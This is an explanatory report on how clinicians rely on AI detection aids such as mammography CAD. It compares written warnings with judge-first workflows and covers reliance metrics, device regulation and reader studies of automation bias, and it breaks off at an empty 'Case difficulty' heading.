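# Warnings and workflow design as ways to change how clinicians rely on AI detection aids

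## What AI detection aids are and how reliance on them is measured

An AI detection aid is software that marks or scores a suspected finding, such as a lesion on a mammogram, for a clinician who makes the final decision. These aids miss some lesions and mark some harmless tissue, so the clinician has to catch the errors without dismissing correct marks. Makers and regulators often attach a written warning that the output must not be the sole basis for a decision. Another approach is to change the workflow, for instance by having the clinician judge the case before seeing the AI output. Comparing the two approaches requires a definition of good reliance and a way to measure it, and researchers have not fully settled on either.

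### Where the clinician's decision falls

In breast screening, an AI detection aid marks suspicious areas on X-ray images or scores the examination, and a radiologist or other trained reader examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. On a chest X-ray, the aid might flag a possible lung cancer, and the clinician decides whether to report the shadow and what should follow. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician in this position as the "final filter", and cautions that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently.

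Colonoscopy differs mainly in its timing. As the endoscopist steers a camera through the bowel, the software highlights possible polyps on the live video, and the endoscopist must decide immediately whether to look closer and whether to remove the growth. Unlike a radiologist, who can look at a mammogram again, the endoscopist may not get another view of a polyp that has moved out of frame. Withholding the AI's marks until the clinician has answered therefore seems much harder during a colonoscopy than at a radiology workstation.

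Correct marks help clinicians considerably. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites randomised trials in which AI support raised cancer detection in Swedish breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, and raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma (a growth that can turn cancerous) from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez hypothesises that aids help in these tasks because a clinician can easily check a mark by inspecting the flagged region. That seems right for marks, but when the AI leaves a lesion unmarked, the clinician has no flagged region to inspect and must search the whole image as if there were no aid.

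The review also covers a system for diabetic eye disease that gives its result without a specialist reading the images. It is not a detection aid in the sense used here, because no clinician makes the decision.

### Automation bias and errors of reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation. In detection work it produces omission errors, where the clinician misses a finding because the AI did not mark it, and commission errors, where the clinician reports a false finding because the AI marked it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias is reportedly strongest when the AI advises that a case is normal. If so, omission errors are the larger worry in screening.

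Both definitions count only errors that occur because of the AI. Readers also miss lesions and report non-existent ones without AI, so counting all their mistakes on cases where the AI was wrong overstates the bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that alerts prescribers to drug errors, accounted for this by including a control condition without the software. Participants failed to detect 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they worked without it, and that excess is the omission effect. Compared with the control, correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect software increased them by 86.6%, so measuring only one of these effects would have been very misleading.

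Clinicians who seem to defer to machines may partly be deferring to advice in general. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human.

Three further terms describe what the clinician does, whatever the cause. Over-reliance means following AI output when it is wrong, under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust is different because it is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

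A reasonable objection to these definitions is that they judge decisions by hindsight. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applications with identical features and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the AI then counts as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart beforehand. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the person followed the AI when it could be expected to do better than the person. This seems clearly better for judging a clinician's decision on a single case, but it is harder to apply in an experiment because it requires estimating how well the AI and the clinician were each likely to do on that case. Grading by outcome requires only the correct answers, but it will count some bad luck as over-reliance.

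### Written warnings and changes to the work

A written warning is text on a label, in a manual or on a screen telling users that the AI can err or that they must not rely on it alone. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used such text in an experiment with 157 British general practitioners (GPs) and a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of bowel cancer. About half the GPs read a description stating that the calculator was "not intended to determine" referral decisions, but also that it discriminated correctly between patients with and without cancer about 90% of the time. Real product text often mixes caution and reassurance in this way, which makes it hard to identify the effect of the caution alone.

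Workflow changes alter what the clinician does or sees. In concurrent reading, the usual arrangement, the case and the AI output appear together. In a judge-first workflow, the clinician records a provisional decision before seeing the output and may then revise it. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes the user think before accepting advice, either by requiring a first answer or by adding a delay. A hard stop is a software step that blocks the user from continuing until they complete a required action. Designers can also change the display, for example by showing the AI's confidence level for a mark.

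Some theory suggests why warnings and workflow changes might have different effects. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two ways a person can go wrong with AI advice. The person may be mistaken about how often the AI is right, which accuracy figures might correct. Or the person may know how often the AI is right but misjudge whether to accept a particular piece of advice, in which case cognitive forcing or a better display might help. A general warning seems to address the first error. It may lower a reader's overall confidence in the AI, but it contains no information about which marks are wrong, so at best it prompts the reader to look harder.

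On-screen confidence messages could be classed as written warnings or as changes to the display, since they are text shown on the display. It is useful to class them by whether the message varies from case to case. "AI can make mistakes", printed under every image, is a written warning. A line reading "confidence 55%" beside one mark and "confidence 98%" beside another is a change to the display, because it could help the reader tell good marks from bad.

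Training is another borderline case. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends teaching clinicians to make an independent first assessment and to take a diagnostic time-out when AI output conflicts with their bedside findings. Clinicians who have learned these habits can still skip them when busy. The workflow itself changes only when they can't skip the step, as when software withholds the AI output until they have recorded a first assessment.

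### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is accuracy, reported separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. A combined score can hide which cases a change came from. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations attached to AI advice and found that they raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants got no better at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, they correctly overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

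A second approach is to measure the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the number of decisions in which the user switched to agree with the system, divided by the number in which the two initially disagreed. Initial agreements have to be excluded because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, they don't show whether the person relied on the AI or reached the same view independently.

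A switch can be a mistake or a correction, so the raw rate cannot distinguish good reliance from bad. Researchers therefore divide it:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

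Both shares would be 100% for a reader who always resolved disagreements correctly.

These measures require a recorded first answer, and collecting one turns the experiment into a judge-first workflow. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used such a design, so most of what this literature reports about switching describes people who had already committed to an answer. Concurrent readers have no first answer to switch from, so split accuracy is the measure that works for comparing judge-first with concurrent reading. The same review found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, which is another reason to be careful when applying their results to clinicians.

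Weight of advice serves for judgements on a numerical scale, such as the probability of cancer. It expresses how far a judgement moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the AI gives 60%, and the radiologist settles on 50%. The radiologist's estimate has moved 30 of the 40 points toward the AI's, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they fully adopted it. If the only possible answers are "lesion" and "no lesion", every disagreement scores either 0 or 1, and the average equals the switch rate, which is the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

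*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. Clinicians' weights for algorithms are similar or somewhat higher. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* reports 0.44 for advice from an algorithm and 0.31 for advice from another clinician. GPs in Pálfi and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.54.

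Few of the GPs' responses were close to that last average. Only 12% fell between 0.4 and 0.6, while the GPs ignored the calculator entirely in 29.0% and adopted its figure outright in 27.2%. The researchers also had to drop the 7% of responses in which the first estimate equalled the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. A more serious limitation is that the formula doesn't account for whether the advice is correct, so the radiologist's 0.75 is the same whether or not the patient has cancer.

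### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 scans, each containing one lesion, the AI marks 90 of the lesions and misses 10. A reader working alone would find 74 of the lesions the AI marks and 6 of those it misses, for a total of 80. The reader and the AI therefore disagree on 22 scans, with the AI right on 16 and the reader right on 6. Both miss the lesion on the other 4 scans, so no way of combining their answers would recover it.

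| How the reader settles the 22 disagreements | Found among the 90 the AI marks | Found among the 10 the AI misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI every time | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Follows the AI in half, at random | 82 | 3 | 85 |
| Follows the AI every time | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Follows the AI only when it is right | 90 | 6 | 96 |

The perfectly selective reader switches in 16 of the 22 disagreements, a rate of 73%. A reader who switches in 16 disagreements picked at random has the same rate but finds only about 87 lesions on average, fewer than one who defers every time. Guo and colleagues call this kind of shortfall discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI the right amount but on the wrong cases. They distinguish it from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. The 96 is a ceiling that real readers will fall short of, because they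 can't always tell who is right.

Now suppose that a warning leads a fully deferring reader to follow the AI in only half of their disagreements, without knowing when the AI is right. The reader relies on the AI less but performs worse, finding 85 lesions instead of 90. If a study tested this reader only on the 10 scans the AI misses, detection would rise from 0 to 3 and the warning would appear to work. If it used only the other 90 scans, full deference would appear better. A fair test needs both kinds of case, with separate results for each.

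The test set also needs a realistic balance of scans the AI gets right and scans it gets wrong. If the AI is right on 90% of scans, losing one percentage point of accuracy on those scans offsets a gain of nine points on the others. The suspicious reader gains 30 points where the AI is wrong but loses about 9 where it is right, so their overall accuracy falls. Researchers often include extra AI errors in their test sets to have enough to study, so a net benefit in such a set can become a net loss in a clinic where the AI errs less often.

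Every scan in the example contains a lesion, so the only errors it can show are missed lesions. Measuring commission errors also requires healthy scans, some with false marks. The results for healthy scans should stay separate from the lesion count, because an unnecessary recall and a missed cancer cause very different amounts of harm.

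## What safety standards and regulators expect warnings to do

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks written warnings below changes to the device itself, and European Union law has a close equivalent. The reasoning behind this ranking gives some support to the idea that judge-first workflows and better displays will work better than warnings on AI detection aids. But its usual examples are hazards such as live electrical parts, which differ in an important way from a misleading mark on a mammogram.

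### The order of risk controls

ISO (2019), the International Organization for Standardization, deals with the choice of risk controls in clause 7.1 of the standard's third edition. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, an explainer from the British standards body, gives the options in order of preference:

1. The manufacturer makes the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot occur.
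2. If that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures that make harm less likely or less severe, such as covers over electrical parts, or alarms.
3. If protective measures do not reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer gives users information, such as warnings, instructions and training.

BSI illustrates the first and last options with single-use devices. A manufacturer can design the device so that nobody can use it twice, or can print a warning against reuse. Unlike the design, the warning protects patients only if the nurse reads, remembers and follows it.

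The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), makes a similar order legally binding. Annex I, as adopted, requires manufacturers to use, "in the following order of priority", safe design, protection measures and information for safety. A separate clause on use error requires them to reduce risks from a device's ergonomic features and place of use, and to consider users' training and working conditions. Over-reliance on AI marks is a foreseeable error, so a manufacturer that addressed it only in the manual would have to explain why it could not reduce the risk further through design.

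Some measures for detection aids are fairly easy to place in this order. Retraining the AI so that it misses fewer lesions is safer design. Withholding its output until the reader has recorded a decision looks like a protective measure. Johner Institute's *Risk minimization*, a consultancy's guide, classes a pop-up about two interacting medications as information, the last group, so "AI can make mistakes" printed under an image clearly belongs there too. A confidence score beside a mark probably does as well, because the order sorts measures by how much they leave to the user, not by how useful the information is.

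Hiding all of a detection aid's output would remove its benefit along with the over-reliance, because the marks that mislead readers come from the same output that helps them. The standard examples lack this trade-off, since covering a high-voltage part takes nothing away from the person using the machine. The European Union's regulation allows for the trade-off by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. BSI likewise explains that manufacturers must check whether a control introduces new risks. Having readers judge a case before they see the aid's marks would introduce a new risk if it led them to reject correct marks.

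The order sets out which measures manufacturers should try first, but it doesn't show how well each one works. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that every control is effective, including warnings. Johner Institute cautions against assuming that information can no longer count as reducing risk. But a manufacturer that claims a warning reduces risk should have evidence that the warning changes how users behave.

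### Why warnings can fail, and what workflow changes do instead

Human-factors researchers commonly treat a warning as a series of steps. The user has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it and act on it, and a failure at any step prevents the later ones. A warning can therefore fail for most users even when each step usually succeeds. If, for illustration, 80% of the users who reach each step complete it, only about 41% of all users will act on the warning.

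Repetition makes people less likely to notice a warning. If the wording is the same on every image, it contains nothing specific to the current one, and readers soon learn to skip it. Alert fatigue in hospital software is a related problem. Repetition can also make the warning less believable, because readers see many correct marks for every wrong one. AHRQ describes the result as automation complacency: people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, and clinicians who rarely see an error may become less vigilant. Warnings can therefore be expected to lose credibility fastest on the most reliable aids.

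A clinician who believes the warning may still not act on it, because searching a whole image for unmarked lesions takes effort. AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation particularly under time pressure or a heavy workload, and that clinics often introduce AI to reduce workload. A clinician who fully followed the warning would lose much of the time the AI saves.

A judge-first workflow bypasses most of this chain. The clinician does not need to believe that the AI makes mistakes, because the software withholds the AI's marks until the clinician has given an answer. The AI therefore cannot influence the first search. AHRQ warns of functional fixedness, in which a clinician who has seen a plausible AI diagnosis becomes less likely to consider alternatives, but this cannot happen before the clinician sees the output.

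Required workflow steps also have weaknesses. If readers must record an answer before seeing the AI's marks, one in a hurry can enter a token answer just to unlock them, so repetition and effort may make the step less effective, as they may with a warning. Recording an answer could also make readers defend it. AHRQ defines confirmation bias as favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs. This bias might lead a reader to dismiss a correct mark that contradicts the first answer and to accept a wrong one that agrees with it. Requiring an answer first could therefore reduce over-reliance partly by increasing under-reliance.

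A confidence score added to the display, like a warning, works only if the reader notices, understands, believes and acts on it. But the score varies from mark to mark, which gives the reader a reason to keep looking at it and some guidance on where extra effort is likely to help.

### The US test of independent review

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption covers software that enables health professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not "rely primarily" on them. This is the best-known US rule about reliance on clinical software, but it does not apply to AI detection aids because it excludes any function that analyses a medical image.

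*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), classifies software that detects and highlights abnormalities in an image as a device, however clearly the software explains its output. The FDA bases this on the wording of the statute, not on any finding that clinicians over-rely more on image software, and adds that it has regulated such products for many years. It does not intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a report summary from a radiologist's own findings and proposes a diagnosis for review, but the rules apply if the same software analyses the image to produce the findings.

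The independent-review test is still a useful guide to what the FDA thinks clinicians need to avoid over-reliance. The agency recommends that developers state who should use the software and on which patients, identify its inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and show what is missing or unexpected in each patient's data. One hypothetical product in the guidance uses a woman's medical record, including her mammography report, to list follow-up options. The product fails the test because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the datasets or the variables behind the recommendation. These are all gaps in information, so a product that filled them could pass even if busy clinicians never reviewed the information, although the FDA adds that some developers may need to run usability tests.

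The FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. At a town hall for industry in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (FDA, 2026), officials confirmed that the statutory criteria themselves had not changed. The agency now advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the details most relevant to the decision first, which fits the chain account of warnings well. It also now considers urgency only under the independent-review test, reasoning that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The same reasoning suggests that written information will help least in colonoscopy, where the endoscopist has to decide while the camera is moving.

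Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, before smartphones were common. The criticism of the citation is fair, but it does little to show that the concern is mistaken, since later medical experiments, including the one on prescribing alerts, have measured omission and commission errors directly. Newer evidence would be more useful for the FDA's more specific claim that the bias increases when action is urgent.

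### What the labels of cleared aids contain

Detection aids are sold in the US as medical devices, and their labels often warn against basing decisions on the aid alone. MammoScreen 2.0, for example, marks and scores suspicious findings on mammograms. Its intended use statement, republished by Innolitics, a firm that reproduces FDA device records, ends with the warning that patient management decisions "should not be made solely on the basis of analysis by MammoScreen". The Innolitics record for MammoScreen 4 contains almost the same sentence, although the listed outputs now include details such as a finding's distance from the nipple.

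A label that warns against relying "solely" on the AI is easy to follow. A radiologist who glances at the image and then accepts every mark has not relied solely on the AI, and could sincerely believe they had followed the label. The statute on exempt software uses the stricter word "primarily". The comparison is a little unfair to device makers, who must also supply performance evidence, but it shows how much over-reliance the label wording allows.

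The labels also describe a workflow. Both versions of MammoScreen are concurrent reading aids, as is Saige-Dx, another mammography product, whose Innolitics summary lists shorter reading time as one of its purposes. The makers therefore warn readers against depending on the marks and, in the same document, describe a workflow that shows the marks from the start. A hospital that wanted readers to judge the images before seeing the marks would be departing from the use the maker describes.

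The FDA requires performance evidence through special controls, the conditions it attaches to a type of device. For image-analysis software, the text that Innolitics reproduces requires the manufacturer to test whether the device improves its users' detection, which is a design duty, and to provide a detailed summary of the testing, which is a duty to inform. This testing protects against an aid that makes readers worse overall, but readers can get a good overall result while deferring completely to the aid, as the reader in the earlier worked example would.

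### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI in medical devices as high-risk where device law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it usually does for diagnostic software. In the text as adopted, the Act's main provisions on reliance apply to different parties.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider, usually the manufacturer | Make the output interpretable and supply instructions covering accuracy, limitations and known risks | Mostly to inform |
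| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can oversee it effectively and can disregard or override its output | To design |
| 26 | Deployer, such as a hospital | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | To organise the work |

Article 14 is the most relevant provision here because it names automation bias. It requires that the people overseeing the system be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a written warning, since warnings are meant to raise awareness and the Act does not prescribe a reading order or a required first answer. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out, so either the provider or the hospital could implement a judge-first workflow.

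Hospitals and manufacturers have until 2 August 2028 before the Act's high-risk duties apply to AI in medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act and was published on 24 July 2026, postponed the start from 2 August 2027. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, the harmonised standards, conformity assessment systems and European Commission guidelines were still in development. How the Act will fit with existing device law is less settled. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, published before the final text, described only a "partial compromise" on that overlap for medical devices. Until August 2028, the Medical Device Regulation's order of priority remains the main EU rule on whether a manufacturer may rely on a warning.

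### Disclaimers in general-purpose chatbots

Developers can let a warning disappear when no rule sets its wording. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, looked for disclaimers in the medical answers of general-purpose AI models released between 2022 and 2025. They submitted 500 health questions, 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, three times each. They worded the image prompts as a patient might, for example "What does my mammogram mean?"

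For the health questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to consult a doctor, so some of the answers without a disclaimer may still have contained a caution.

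For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not fit their own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three 2025 models included almost none. A simple average across the four models and three image types is about 10%, which is still a decline from 2023 but a much smaller one.

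More accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers on images (a correlation of −0.64). Developers may have become less cautious as their models improved, but newer models were also more accurate, so the study cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of release date. The models were also more likely to include a disclaimer when an image appeared high-risk, which is different from when the AI is likely to be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34% of all mammograms and 52% of those with the most suspicious rating.

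These systems are chatbots answering patient-style questions, and none had been cleared as a detection aid. The decline is therefore not evidence that warnings are disappearing from device labels, and the MammoScreen wording suggests that they are not. Sharma and colleagues recommend making disclaimers compulsory in medical answers, but they measured only whether the disclaimers appeared. Testing whether a disclaimer changes what readers do requires experiments on people.

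### Predictions that experiments can test

The accounts of warnings and workflow changes lead to different predictions. Researchers can test most of these by measuring clinicians' accuracy separately on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong.

- A general warning should reduce reliance on good and bad output alike. Readers should find slightly more of the lesions the AI misses and slightly fewer of those it marks.
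- The effect of a warning should fade as readers see it again and meet mostly correct output. It should also be smaller under time pressure.
- Judge-first reading should help most with lesions the AI leaves unmarked, since the reader has already searched the image without it. If readers become attached to their first answers, they will also reject more correct marks.
- Confidence scores should improve accuracy on both kinds of case, but only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. A wrong mark with a high score should do more harm than a wrong mark with no score.
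- Required steps should fade too if readers can get past them with a token answer. The sign would be first answers that become quicker and less accurate over time.

A warning that helped readers catch AI errors without losing any correct findings would be strong evidence against ranking warnings last for these aids. So would a judge-first workflow that only replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. The predictions that effects will fade are the hardest to test, because a reader who sees a few dozen cases in one sitting has little chance to get used to anything.

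## Reader studies of how clinicians respond to wrong AI findings

Clinicians often accept wrong AI findings, and in mammography even very experienced radiologists do. Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose correct answers are known. These studies are good evidence that over-reliance is a real problem, but much weaker evidence of how large it is in a clinic, because the test sets contain far more cancers and AI errors than clinicians normally see.

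### Wrong grades on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a grade for each. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the AI was right | Graded correctly when the AI was wrong |
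|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a report from RSNA, which publishes the journal.

The 60-point gap in the first row compares mammograms with correct and wrong AI suggestions, so it does not measure the harm done by the AI, which would require a comparison with unaided reading. Correct suggestions presumably raised some scores in the middle column, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade. If inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of both sets correctly without AI, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and correct ones raised it by 20. A wrong grade also does not always mean a missed cancer,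 since some neighbouring grades lead to the same next step.

The order of the mammograms probably increased over-reliance. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave the radiologists reason to trust the system just before it began to make mistakes. Some early trust is realistic, because clinicians using a good detection aid would also see mostly correct output, though not a perfect record.

The high error rate may have had the opposite effect, because an attentive radiologist has many chances to notice errors and become wary when 30% of suggestions are wrong. Radiologists might therefore follow any single error more readily in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Overall accuracy would still be higher there. With the inexperienced group's figures, it would be about 77% if the AI were wrong on 5% of cases, compared with about 62% if it were wrong on 30%.

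### Cancers the AI did not mark

A more recent experiment gives a much better estimate of the harm because the same people read the same cases with and without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recruited 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial aid from Lunit. The aid marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on 28, missing the cancer in 14 and putting false marks on the images of 14 healthy women.

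For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI, or about 10 cancers, to 39% with it, or five or six. The unaided reading serves as a control, so this drop is reasonably direct evidence of omission errors.

Median specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared, rose rather than fell on the cases with false marks, from 21% to 39%. One possible reason is that a low-scoring mark can reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the 10 readers marked a false finding on it without AI, and two did with AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024)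 used software from the same company and counted an examination as positive only if it scored at least 40. A reader who sees a 35 could reasonably conclude that the region is probably harmless, so some of these false marks may have given readers useful information.

The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would raise specificity and lower sensitivity. Because the unaided round always came first, the design cannot fully separate this change from the effect of the AI.

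### Whether readers failed to look

A reader can miss a cancer by never looking at it, or by looking at it and dismissing it. *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* cites eye-tracking work in which Kundel and colleagues found that radiologists sometimes rested their gaze on a cancer and still did not report it. The type of miss matters when choosing a remedy, because even if readers judge the image before seeing the aid's marks, those who noticed a lesion could still withdraw their finding when the aid did not mark it.

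Taib and colleagues tracked their readers' eye movements. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort, and Hall (2026) quotes their interpretation in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. Pesapane goes further in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the visual search "contracted".

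The difference in fixation rate seems too small for a weaker search to be the whole explanation. It comes to about one fixation over a 30-second reading, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. A fixation rate also doesn't show whether the reader looked at the cancer. The published figures fit a slightly weaker search, but in many cases readers may have seen the lesion and deferred to the AI. To separate the two kinds of miss, researchers would need to report how often and for how long readers looked at the cancers they missed.

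Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds versus 0.56 without it). Taib and colleagues' abstract reports this difference for the healthy cases with false marks, but AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. Either way, a difference of 0.02 seconds is little evidence of what caused the misses.

According to Hall, readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, even though they did not know which cases those were. This may be because correct marks draw readers' eyes to cancers, but they get no such cue when the AI misses one. The study included only six healthy cases that the AI correctly left unmarked, too few to show whether readers search less whenever the AI marks nothing.

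Other eye-tracking experiments suggest that AI can redirect a search without necessarily reducing it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas of the mammogram and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the experiment had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that reading time stayed at about 30 seconds. Looking less at the rest of the breast is efficient when the AI has marked the cancer, but risky when the cancer is in an unmarked area. By contrast, in a pilot experiment on chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, boxes around suspected lesions led readers to the lesions faster, yet the readers took longer overall and covered more of the lungs.

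### Experience

Experience reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists at all three levels of experience did about equally well when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced. The inexperienced were also the most likely to accept a grade that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests in practice.

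AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a smaller difference in an experiment that Pesapane led with six breast radiologists. The researchers altered 30% of the AI's grades by one step. When readers saw the AI's grade before deciding, the two least experienced followed the altered grade in 41.7% of cases and the two most experienced in 30.0%. That difference amounts to about seven cases, so it adds little evidence by itself.

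The divide was much sharper among the 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). The residents read written descriptions of 15 invented patients' scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next. Residents in their first three years chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Fourth- and fifth-year residents chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

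Wrong AI output barely affected these advanced residents, even though they had far less experience than the experts in Dratsch and colleagues' study. The task probably explains this. The text already described the scan findings, and the wrong risk estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a resident who knew the usual management could recognise the error. A radiologist reading a mammogram has to find and interpret the lesion first. Experience seems to protect clinicians best when they can easily check the AI output against what they already know.

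*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in another text task, deciding from case histories whether a child might have autism. When the software was wrong, trainees got every decision wrong, while fully trained clinicians got two-thirds right. The software was wrong on only two case histories, so these results are based on few decisions. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training, but their experiment did not test it.

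### Time pressure

The best evidence on time pressure here comes from a pathology study in which experts estimated a quantity rather than detected a lesion. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts answered alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown.

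The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. But in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. Half of these errors occurred with the countdown and half without it, so time pressure did not make them more frequent.

Time pressure did increase experts' reliance on the AI in general. On a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1, the average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. In the cases where the AI misled them, experts' estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. This second result is less clear and could easily be chance, since each average comes from only 19 estimates and the errors varied widely.

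The 7% figure looks mild beside the mammography results partly because the denominators differ. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. The share would be higher if they had included only cases where the AI could have misled someone. However, some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings, which the study couldn't measure because nobody read the images twice without AI.

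Experience helped here too, with reliance falling by about 0.06 for each step up across four experience bands. Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates tended to rely on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more.

A countdown also only partly reproduces the conditions of a busy clinic. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a fixed time limit on each case. A clinician near the end of a long list may be tired as well as hurried.

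### Case difficulty

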